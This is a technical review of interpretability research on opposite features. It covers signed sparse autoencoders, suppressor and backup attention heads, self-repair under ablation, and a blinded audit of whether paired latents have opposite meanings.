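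In tests on four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. One of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. AbsTopK latents were also slightly better for steering. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with them raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. It lowered a general knowledge score by 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for TopK.

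A signed latent can write in two directions, so AbsTopK effectively has twice as many directions as a TopK SAE with the same number of latents. It could reconstruct activations better for this reason alone, even if few features came in opposing pairs. A fairer test would give AbsTopK half as many latents.

Wieciech and colleagues ran this test with a signed version of the gated SAE, a design that decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. For each latent, the signed version works as follows:

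1. It measures the input's position t along the latent's axis, relative to the decoder's bias.
2. It computes a gate value π = αt + β, where α and β are learned.
3. It compares π with two thresholds. The latent is positive if π is above δ⁺, negative if π is below −δ⁻ and zero in between.
4. If the latent fires, it multiplies t by a learned gain to get the activation (leaving aside a small offset).

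With α = 1, β = 0, both thresholds at 0.5 and a gain of 1, the positions 2, −0.3 and −1.4 give activations of 2, 0 and −1.4. The thresholds determine whether the latent fires, but they don't reduce its activation when it does. The silent zone doesn't have to be centered on zero. With β = 0.4, it runs from −0.9 to 0.1 instead of from −0.5 to 0.5.

The possible saving depends on how many features come in opposite pairs. Suppose a non-negative SAE has H latents, one for each feature, and a share p of the features belong to such pairs. A signed SAE needs (1 − p)H latents for the unpaired features and pH/2 for the paired ones, which gives

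signed width = H(1 − p/2)

If p = 0.2, the width falls by 10%. It can be halved only if every feature has an opposite. Each signed latent needs three parameters in addition to the *d* that specify its direction, so the total number of parameters falls when (1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d, or p > 6/(d + 3). For the 2,048-dimensional models that Wieciech and colleagues used, this threshold is only about 0.29%.

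They compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to non-negative gated SAEs with either 32,768 or 16,384 latents, at three sites in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The table shows the signed SAE's result minus the non-negative SAE's when an average of 64 latents are active per token. R² is the share of variance explained, and dead latents are those that never fire in the evaluation.

| Model and site | R², against 32,768 latents | R², against 16,384 latents | Share of dead latents, against 32,768 | Share of dead latents, against 16,384 |
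|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 | −0.735 | −0.476 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.349 | −0.262 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | −0.543 | −0.019 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 | −0.820 | −0.518 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 | −0.622 | −0.568 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.413 | +0.102 |

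The signed SAE did better on MLP outputs, slightly worse on attention outputs and about the same on the residual stream. With more latents active, its deficit on attention outputs grew to as much as 0.025 in SmolLM3-3B. On that model's residual stream, even the non-negative SAE of the same width was slightly more accurate and had fewer dead latents than the signed one.

The dead latents make it hard to conclude from these results that half of a non-negative dictionary is redundant. On SmolLM3-3B's MLP outputs, with about 121 latents active per token, 83.5% of the wide SAE's latents were dead. That left about 5,400 in use, while the signed SAE used nearly all of its 16,384. The signed SAE had half the nominal width but about three times as many working latents, so much of its advantage may have come from keeping latents alive rather than from merging opposites.

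A latent that uses both signs does not necessarily represent a natural pair, either. The share of latents with measurable activity on both sides ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the site and the width. Wieciech and colleagues warn that this share is neither an upper nor a lower bound on p, because a signed SAE can also put unrelated features on one axis. If two features never occur together and their directions have cosine similarity c ≤ 0, sharing an axis loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the signal. The loss is zero for exact opposites, 10% at c = −0.8 and 50% for directions at right angles. Training should therefore tend to pair opposites, but may pair features that are less opposed when latents are scarce. A blinded audit found few latents whose two sides had nameable opposite meanings.

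The signed SAE was also less stable to train. With 32,768 latents, its reconstructions of SmolLM3-3B's residual stream sometimes collapsed, with R² falling as low as −4.3, far worse than always outputting the mean. The collapse began once the thresholds were no longer held fixed. Starting with small thresholds and resetting those of dead latents prevented it. Earlier trial runs with half as many latents had also become unstable without the resets, so width alone was not the cause.

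### Do signed dictionaries agree with each other?

If the division into pairs comes from the SAE, removing it might also make SAEs more consistent across training runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and activations, ignoring differences in the order and sign of the latents. Under this definition, it doesn't matter which pole of an axis is positive in a given run.

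Opposite latents are an obstacle to identifiability because the standard theory of sparse coding allows negative values and assumes that no two dictionary directions lie close to the same line. Nelson and colleagues therefore replaced TopK with AbsTopK and compared pairs of training runs. On activations from Pythia-160M, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.81 to 0.87, and the overlap in which latents were active rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On DINOv2, the similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.86 and the overlap hardly changed. A similarity of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees, so even the more stable dictionaries were far from identical.

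Nelson and colleagues also tested AbsTopK with two additions. One was a penalty that pushes the directions of latents that fire together closer to right angles, and the other was an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. On real activations, neither produced a more stable dictionary than AbsTopK alone. The version with both had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable dictionaries.

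Their results disagree with those of Zhu and colleagues on accuracy. AbsTopK had a higher reconstruction error than TopK on both Pythia-160M (0.177 against 0.166) and DINOv2 (0.235 against 0.217). Nelson and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the discrepancy. On synthetic data, where they made every coefficient signed, AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318. If most features in real networks varied in two directions, AbsTopK should have had a similar advantage there. It didn't, which suggests that such features may be a minority, although training difficulties could also be responsible.

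AbsTopK also did worse on a test in which researchers remove a misleading association by setting latents to zero, scoring 0.330 against TopK's 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favor TopK, because when latents can't be negative, zero clearly means that a concept is absent. Zhu and colleagues had found that AbsTopK did better on this kind of test too.

### What is in the network and what is in the dictionary

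Sun and colleagues wrote *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mainly in reply to researchers who regard dense latents as training artifacts and add penalties to remove them. They argue that dense latents track real signals in the network. This is compatible with the view that SAEs produce the pairs, even though the title might suggest otherwise, because an SAE could divide each signal in two. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the SAE seems to use two latents for a single line.

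For one pair in layer 25, for example, the combined activation of the two latents correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along the pair's axis, the entropy fell. The effect was much smaller when they froze the normalization step that rescales the residual stream, which suggests that the model uses the axis to control its confidence through that step. The model appears to use the axis as one adjustable quantity, which does not require two separate features, and the division into two latents comes from the dictionary.

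Evidence of this kind exists for only some dense pairs. At several layers, a pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove the latents aligned with this component or add many more, so they don't seem to depend on a particular setting. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. In some middle-layer pairs, each latent even seems to respond to different things in different contexts.

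The evidence is also stronger for the dense subspace as a whole than for the individual axes in it. The retraining experiment removed the whole subspace at once. Dense signals are often present together, so an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from mixtures of their directions. Its axes may therefore not be the ones the network uses, a problem Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence for an axis is stronger when a separate test ties it to a function, as with the entropy pair.

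The dictionary explanation is plausible but unproven for opposite latents that fire rarely. An SAE would learn the same pair from one rare signed quantity as from two rare features that share a line, and merging the pair into one signed latent would reconstruct the activations equally well in either case. Telling the two cases apart would require testing whether the network uses the whole axis as a single scale or uses each side separately. None of these studies has tested this for rarely active pairs.

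This explanation can't apply to pairs that researchers find without a dictionary, such as the opposite filters in AlexNet's first layer. Those filters may still have a similar cause, since AlexNet's ReLU units, like the dictionary's non-negative latents, can't output negative values.

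## The view that opposing units compete, and what happens when one is removed

AlexNet's opposite filters look like competitors, but a further experiment suggests that each pair carries the two halves of one signal. Shang and colleagues replaced ReLU with an activation function called CReLU, which returns two numbers for every filter:

CReLU(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(−z))

If a filter's response is −2, ReLU returns 0 and CReLU returns (0, 2), so one filter can replace an opposite pair. In networks trained with CReLU, the pairs vanished. A small image classifier using CReLU, with half as many filters and parameters, made slightly fewer errors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs (9.4% instead of 10.2%). The network's opposite filters therefore seem to have the same cause as the opposite latents of a non-negative SAE.

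Like the latents d₁ and d₂, two exactly opposite filters are never active on the same patch of an image, so they can't compete there. But vision and language models also contain opposing units that are active together. Removing one of these units changes what the others do, which complicates ablation.

### Inhibition in vision models

A unit can lower another's activation through a negative weight. Suppose a unit in an image classifier computes ReLU(s − p), where s measures how much an image looks like an Irish setter and p how much it looks like a spaniel. With s = 2, the output is 2 when p = 0 and 0.5 when p = 1.5. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence, meaning that adding a concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. The unit also needs a source of positive activation, such as s or a constant bias, because otherwise there would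 be nothing to lower.

To see how common this is, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer of three classifiers and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the patches the unit responded to least.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Units with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
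| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The last column probably overstates how much these networks rely on absences. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activation, so the patches should lower activation more than random ones do for almost any unit with negative weights. In the first two models, the measured activation is also an average over the whole image, so a patch can lower it through its own negative values without weakening the unit's response to the rest of the image.

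Their test of whole predictions is more informative. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important unit in the second-to-last layer and pasted eight of that unit's least activating patches into the image. This changed the prediction in 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch can also change the prediction by adding evidence for another class, as a spaniel's snout does for "spaniel". Inhibition alone still had an effect, but a much smaller one. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

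Attempts to remove a feature's influence can also fail when a network encodes the feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalized the model for using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches beside the malignant lesions instead, the corrected model recognized only 17% of them, because it still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Penalizing both uses raised the share recognized to 43%.

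A negative weight has no effect when the unit would have been inactive anyway. In the example above, s = 0 gives an output of 0 whether p is 0 or 1.5. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at once. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, some of these "tense" images contain a curve in the detector's preferred orientation in one place and a curve in an opposing orientation elsewhere.

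Some computations are impossible without inhibition. An example is exclusive or (XOR), which should return 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute it with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

With one input on, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 1. With both on, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0. Both hidden units respond to the same direction, x₁ + x₂, but h₁ raises the output and h₂ lowers it. A search for antipodal directions among the input weights would miss this kind of opposition.

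Superposition can produce a similar pattern for a different reason. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, because the network used negative weights to cancel interference between features that shared hidden units. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images strongly excited and inhibited many different units, which Hamblin and colleagues take as a sign of superposition. Some of the opposition in deep layers may therefore be a side effect of representing more features than there are units.

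Competing units and opposite filters also tend to appear at different depths, which is another reason to separate them. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much each channel in ResNet-50 (one filter applied across the whole image) raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some places in the image tended to strongly lower it at others. This correlation weakened with depth, and channels increasingly only raised or only lowered the score. Separate units for and against an answer are therefore more typical of late layers, while AlexNet's opposite filters are most common in the first layer.

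### Attention heads that lower the correct answer

The best-studied competing units in language models are attention heads in GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied them using a task called indirect object identification, with sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which should end with "Anna". Before producing a word, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The paper measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averaged 3.56.

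Wang and colleagues identify three heads in late layers, which they call name movers, that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer.head), attend to the same name and lower its logit. The researchers speculate that these negative heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

*Copy Suppression* examines head 10.7 and shows that its behavior is not specific to this task. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love", and the head lowers that prediction. The researchers deleted everything the head does except lowering predictions of tokens that the model already predicts and that have appeared earlier in the text. On ordinary web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. Removing the head's direct effect made the model more confident but its predictions worse on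 average, so this opposition is useful to the model.

It is less clear how far this account extends to downward pushes in general. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that a token that narrowly lost did not receive more downward pressure than other tokens. In every model tested, its ratio of negative to positive contributions was within 0.02 of its competitor's. Removing the eight components that most lowered the losing token's logit raised that logit by about as much as the same operation raised the competitor's. The paper concludes that thousands of components push down on every token in every context, and that this pressure is not a signal about any particular token.

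A negative contribution is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a suppressor. The evidence is stronger if the contribution depends on what other units promote, as it does for head 10.7. *Copy Suppression* calculated from the weights which earlier token the head would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head would attend most to the predicted token itself.

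### Direct and total effects

A suppressor that responds to another unit makes that unit look less important under ablation. Suppose unit A adds 3 to a logit, and a later suppressor subtracts half of whatever A adds. An experimenter could intervene in several ways:

| Intervention | A | Suppressor | Sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove A and let the suppressor respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
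| Remove A and hold the suppressor fixed | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Remove the suppressor | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1.5 |

The second row shows an ordinary ablation. Everything after A runs again on the altered input, and the resulting change of −1.5 is A's total effect. The third row shows A's direct effect, −3, which is the change when later components keep their outputs from the intact run.

The total effect is the right quantity for someone who plans to delete A, because it shows what the model would do without A. The direct effect measures how much A itself writes to the output. It is more useful for working out what different components do, but it doesn't predict the result of a deletion, and no ordinary ablation would leave this model with a logit of −1.5.

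A unit can also have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. In the name task, four heads in layers 7 and 8 shift the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. These heads write little to the output, but without them the name movers would copy the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of effect with path patching, which replaces a head's activation with one from a different prompt, but only along chosen routes through the network. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they changed what the output layer received from it and prevented the change from passing through other heads.

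Researchers usually estimate a component's direct effect by projecting its output onto the direction that determines a token's logit. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, this method becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output. They suggest that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

### Opposition and redundancy

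When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, partly because the negative heads had less to suppress and partly because other heads began copying the correct name. Wang and colleagues identified eight of these heads, which they call backup name movers.

Suppressors and backups both make an ablation look less damaging, a suppressor because its opposition weakens when A is removed, and a backup because it takes over A's role. Suppose the example also contains a backup that contributes 0 while A is active and 1 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1, so the total effect of removing A is only −0.5, although A's direct contribution is 3.

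An experimenter can tell a suppressor from a backup by removing each one while A is still present. Removing the suppressor raises the sum by 1.5, while removing the backup changes nothing. When A is removed, a suppressor that simply stops subtracting can restore at most 1.5 of the loss, whereas a backup could in principle restore all of it.

For the name task, *Copy Suppression* measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose after the name movers were removed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise, so most of it came from other heads. The weights show why both the negative heads and the backup heads respond. When the name movers promote a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers has the opposite effect on each.

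Head 11.10 both opposes the name movers and serves as a backup for another suppressor, head 10.7. If the experimenter removes head 10.7, the token it was suppressing remains a strong prediction, so head 11.10 suppresses it more.

Backup components may contribute almost nothing in an intact model, so tests on that model can easily miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes a circuit, then looks for components that have become important. It finds backups that searches of the intact model can't identify, and concludes that a component's importance depends on which other components remain.

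Why training produces backups is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards robustness to missing parts. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. The paper also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the model's most likely token, so opposition is not limited to attention heads.

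### Was the compensation there before the ablation?

Researchers call these responses self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that each compensating unit already responds to the ablated unit in the intact model and keeps responding in the same way once that unit's signal is gone, so the network is not reacting to damage, as the name suggests. The suppressor in the example above fits this account because it subtracts half of A's contribution both before and after A is removed.

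To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention instead of deleting units. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They set the core to values between those it took on a statement and on its partner, and labeled each value with a dose λ, which is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway between and −1 at the partner's value. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct answer.

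If units switched on only after damage, their contributions should stay flat as the dose changed and then rise suddenly. Instead, most followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ measures how the unit responds to the core. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so their contributions rose as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. The contributions of the other 16 weakened along with the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

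They repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads that the intervention could affect, seven followed a linear trend, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it does not show that opposition and redundancy are the same, because suppressors and backups can both have negative slopes. If removing A's signal corresponds to a dose of 0, the suppressor in the example contributes −1.5 at a dose of 1 and 0 at a dose of 0, so its slope is −1.5 and its own contribution, which is what remains without A's signal, is 0. The backup contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 1 at a dose of 0, so its slope is −1 and its own contribution is 1.

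Measuring the dose also shows a problem with standard ablations. Suppose the core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −3. This removes the evidence that the statement is true, but it also pushes the model toward "false" harder than the false statement itself would, and later units respond to both changes. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 across the dataset, but not for every statement. Two studies that use different ablations could therefore measure different amounts of self-repair in the same model.

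Ahmad and colleagues present their account as a single explanation for self-repair. By their description, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) judged self-repair noisy and unlikely to have one mechanism. That study attributed some of it to normalization, because when an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, rescaling magnifies what is left. Ahmad and colleagues found that this rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

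Their own evidence is still narrow because it comes mainly from a single true-or-false task. They chose the later units for having weights that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 others may not hold for units in general. The responses change smoothly across the intermediate doses, but many smooth curves would look nearly straight over such a short range.

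### How much the rest of the network restores

If compensation were always complete, ablation would be almost useless for finding important components. In practice it is often partial, and researchers can measure it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, do this for the name task by splitting the effect of an ablation into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the harm, measured as the fall in the logit difference. R is how much the suppressors weaken, B is the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalization. In the example with a suppressor and a backup, D = 3, R = 1.5, B = 1 and N = 0, so H = 0.5.

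In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, the researchers removed the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name, and the network offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Suppressors accounted for 0.32 of this and other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The suppressors had subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so most of their suppression disappeared.

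Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. In each one they removed enough heads to cause a direct loss of about 0.8 logits. They also repeated the ablation with some later heads frozen at their original outputs, first the backup heads that had responded most, and then the two main suppressors as well. The table shows the harm as a percentage of the direct loss in the ordinary ablation.

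| Parameters | Nothing frozen | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 47% | 61% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that promote the correct name left that name further ahead than before when nothing was frozen, so the harm was negative. Freezing the heads that respond to the removal raised the harm in the 410M model from −8% to 91% of the direct loss. An ordinary ablation, which freezes nothing, would therefore wrongly suggest that the removed heads are useless or even harmful.

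The larger models restored much less, about 46% of the loss at 2.8 billion parameters and 32% at 6.9 and 12 billion. One reason is that they had less suppression to release. Before any ablation, suppressors subtracted an amount equal to about 25% of the logit difference in the 410M model, but only about 5% in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest, based on correlational evidence, that small models first promote the answer too strongly and then correct it, while large ones overshoot less.

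If the trend continues, ablation should be more trustworthy in large models than early work on GPT-2 Small implied. The trend also appeared in OPT, another model family, and in tests that reduced the numerical precision of the heads' weights instead of removing the heads. But these results all come from one templated task, and the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters.

In the three largest models, freezing both groups of heads produced more harm than the direct loss, and twice as much at 2.8 billion parameters. The components that remained free still responded, and on net they made the damage worse. Recovering the direct effect exactly would require freezing every later component, including normalization.

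Adding up the responses can also understate backup. In the 12B model, the changes in the other attention heads' direct contributions summed to just 0.07 logits, but freezing the main backup heads raised the harm by about 0.30 logits. Those heads' effects on later components explain some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they have not tested. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, compared with one in the 1B model, and some of the other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and hidden the repair.

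## Whether the two sides of a pair are opposites in meaning or effect

The three explanations imply different relationships between the two sides of a pair. If a network pairs features to save space, the features only need to be rare or seldom occur together, and their meanings can be unrelated. If a dictionary has split one signed quantity into two latents, one should respond to high values of that quantity and the other to low values. Competing units should have opposite effects on the output, but they may respond to the same input, as head 10.7 and the name movers in GPT-2 Small do.

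Meaning and effect need separate tests. Two sides are opposite in meaning if a person who read the texts that activate each side would call the sides opposites. They are opposite in effect if steering the model toward one side changes its output in the opposite way from steering it toward the other.

### Pairs that look like real opposites

Zhu and colleagues illustrated their method, AbsTopK, with a single latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They had thousands of latents to choose from, so finding one that separates two given words is weak evidence about the rest.

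Some dense pairs also have contrasts that are easy to describe. In layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a pair in which one latent fires on words that carry much of a sentence's content and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

The best-documented contrast is between things a model knows about and things it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each type of entity, they scored each SAE latent by the share of known entities on which it fired minus the share of unknown ones. They chose the known-entity latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest, and chose an unknown-entity latent in the same way with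 the subtraction reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These latents also have opposite effects. Some attention heads in later layers move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for known entities, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. In the chat version, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced how often it declined, and led it to invent an answer about a basketball player who doesn't exist.

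The known-entity and unknown-entity latents are probably not opposite ends of one axis. Ferrando and colleagues selected them by when they fire, not by their directions. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which audits the same latents, places the known-entity latent in layer 13 and the unknown-entity latent in layer 15, so they come from different dictionaries. The uneven effects of steering also suggest that they are not opposites. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, refusals fell sharply. If "known" were the other end of that axis, steering strongly toward it should have lowered refusals at least as much, but it did not. The comparison isn't exact, because the weight change affected every layer and token and the steering did not. The unevenness may not be general, either, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity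 Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

The two latents could have opposite effects without sharing an axis if one suppresses what the other promotes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) cites an example from earlier work, in which a model declines to answer by default and features for recognized entities suppress that default. The paper also reports a search of a small model's dictionary for latents related to refusing and to making up an answer. The search found several for the style of a refusal, including apology, polite phrasing and official-sounding language, but none that marked a made-up answer. A behavior can therefore have its own latents even when its apparent opposite has none.

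### A blinded audit of 150 latents

These examples show that opposites exist, but not how common they are. To estimate this, Wieciech and colleagues audited the signed SAEs they had trained at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They sampled 25 latents per site (150 in total) from those that used both signs, and fixed the random seed for the sample before looking at any text. For each side of a latent, they collected the eight passages with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the other passages that activated it. They highlighted the activating token but removed the activation values and any label of which side was positive.

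Two frontier language models judged the passages independently. Each judge described both sides and then classified the relation between them as coherent opposition, the same subject without opposition, unrelated, or impossible to determine. The judges also classified items from three comparison groups, without being told which group each item came from.

| Items | Number | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|---|
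| Two sides of one signed gated latent | 150 | 64% |
| Sides taken at random from different latents | 30 | 65% |
| Two sides of one AbsTopK latent | 30 | 59% |
| Two near-opposite latents from a non-negative SAE | 30 | 63% |

Of the 135 signed gated latents with a consensus judgment, only two, or 1.5%, showed coherent opposition (95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%). The rate for random pairings was 0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their latents would show coherent opposition more often than random pairings, and they report that the data do not support it. One of the exceptions, in Pythia-1B, separates plural nouns for concrete, countable things from those for abstract ones. Both judges described this contrast independently.

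The two judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Both correctly labeled all four test items that were obvious opposites, so they could recognize clear cases. On another 12 items, the researchers split passages from the same side of a latent into two sets, and the judges saw a relation between the sets 75% of the time. The judges therefore miss some real relations, but opposites could be common only if the judges missed nearly all of them.

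A more serious limitation is that many latents were hard to interpret. Both judges could make at least partial sense of both sides for only 36% of the signed latents, or about 54. The others may contain oppositions that the judges couldn't recognize. But even among the interpretable latents, only two of about 54 were opposites, which is less than 4%. The sample also excluded latents that use only one sign, so the share among all latents is presumably lower.

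The non-negative pairs matter most for the dictionary explanation. Their two sides did not look related more often than random pairings did, as they should have if the pairs were usually one nameable quantity split in two. However, 30 pairs is a small sample, and the researchers did not select them for density, whereas the pairs that Sun and colleagues studied were dense. The audit also covered only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and pairs in larger models might be easier to name.

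Wieciech and colleagues conclude that they should have expected this result. SAE training pairs features by their geometry and by how rarely they occur together, not by whether a person would call them opposites. One latent they picked as an illustration responds on one side to sentences about education-reform groups and on the other to sentences about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) gives a plainer example from a different kind of dictionary, a latent that responds on one side to words like "world", "global" and "international" and on the other to "believe", "think" and "feel".

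### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

Two sides with unrelated meanings can still have opposite effects. To test this, Wieciech and colleagues set the activations of the latents from the audit to chosen values, or doses. If a latent has activation a and decoder direction d, setting it to a dose a* means changing the model's activation vector to

x' = x + (a* − a)d

For example, if a = 1.2 and a* = −2, the edit adds −3.2d. For each latent they used seven doses, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive values that the latent takes on ordinary text, and applied them to 12 new passages. They recorded how each dose changed the log-probability of every possible next token, and compared the two extreme doses with a sign-consistency score:

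S = −corr(Δ⁺, Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ list the changes in each token's log-probability at the most positive and most negative doses, and corr is their correlation across the vocabulary. For example, if there are only three tokens and the positive dose changes their log-probabilities by 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3, the score is 1 when the negative dose changes them by −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and −1 when it produces the same changes as the positive dose. The score doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so it would still be 1 in the first case if the negative dose had half the effect.

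| What the researchers pushed in both directions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| One signed gated latent, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| One signed gated latent, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| One AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| A random direction, with edits of the same size | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two near-opposite latents from a non-negative SAE | −0.38 to −0.71 |

The ranges cover different sites. The mean was 0.83 over all 146 signed gated latents that the researchers could evaluate. Intermediate doses mostly had intermediate effects, so the effects of these latents are graded rather than all-or-nothing.

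We can make the scores easier to interpret by splitting the changes into a part that reverses when the dose changes sign and a part that stays the same. If the two parts are uncorrelated and have variances R and C, then

S = (R − C) / (R + C)

A score of 0.83 means about 92% of the variance reverses. For random directions, only about 26% to 33% does, so most of the effect is the same whichever way the researchers push. Wieciech and colleagues interpret this shared part as general damage to the model's predictions.

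An axis can control the output in both directions without having a meaning we can name, because much of the computation after an edit is close to linear. Suppose a latent writes directly to the output, and each unit of activation raises the logit of "global" by 0.5, lowers that of "think" by 0.4 and leaves "table" unchanged. A dose of 2 changes the three logits by 1, −0.8 and 0, and a dose of −2 changes them by −1, 0.8 and 0. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token, which doesn't affect the correlation, so the score is exactly 1. This calculation doesn't require "global" and "think" to be opposites in meaning.

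In a purely linear model, even a random direction would score 1. The low scores for random directions come from nonlinear steps in later layers, which respond to an unfamiliar push in much the same way whether it is positive or negative. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model's output depends consistently on the axis, but not evidence about what the axis means.

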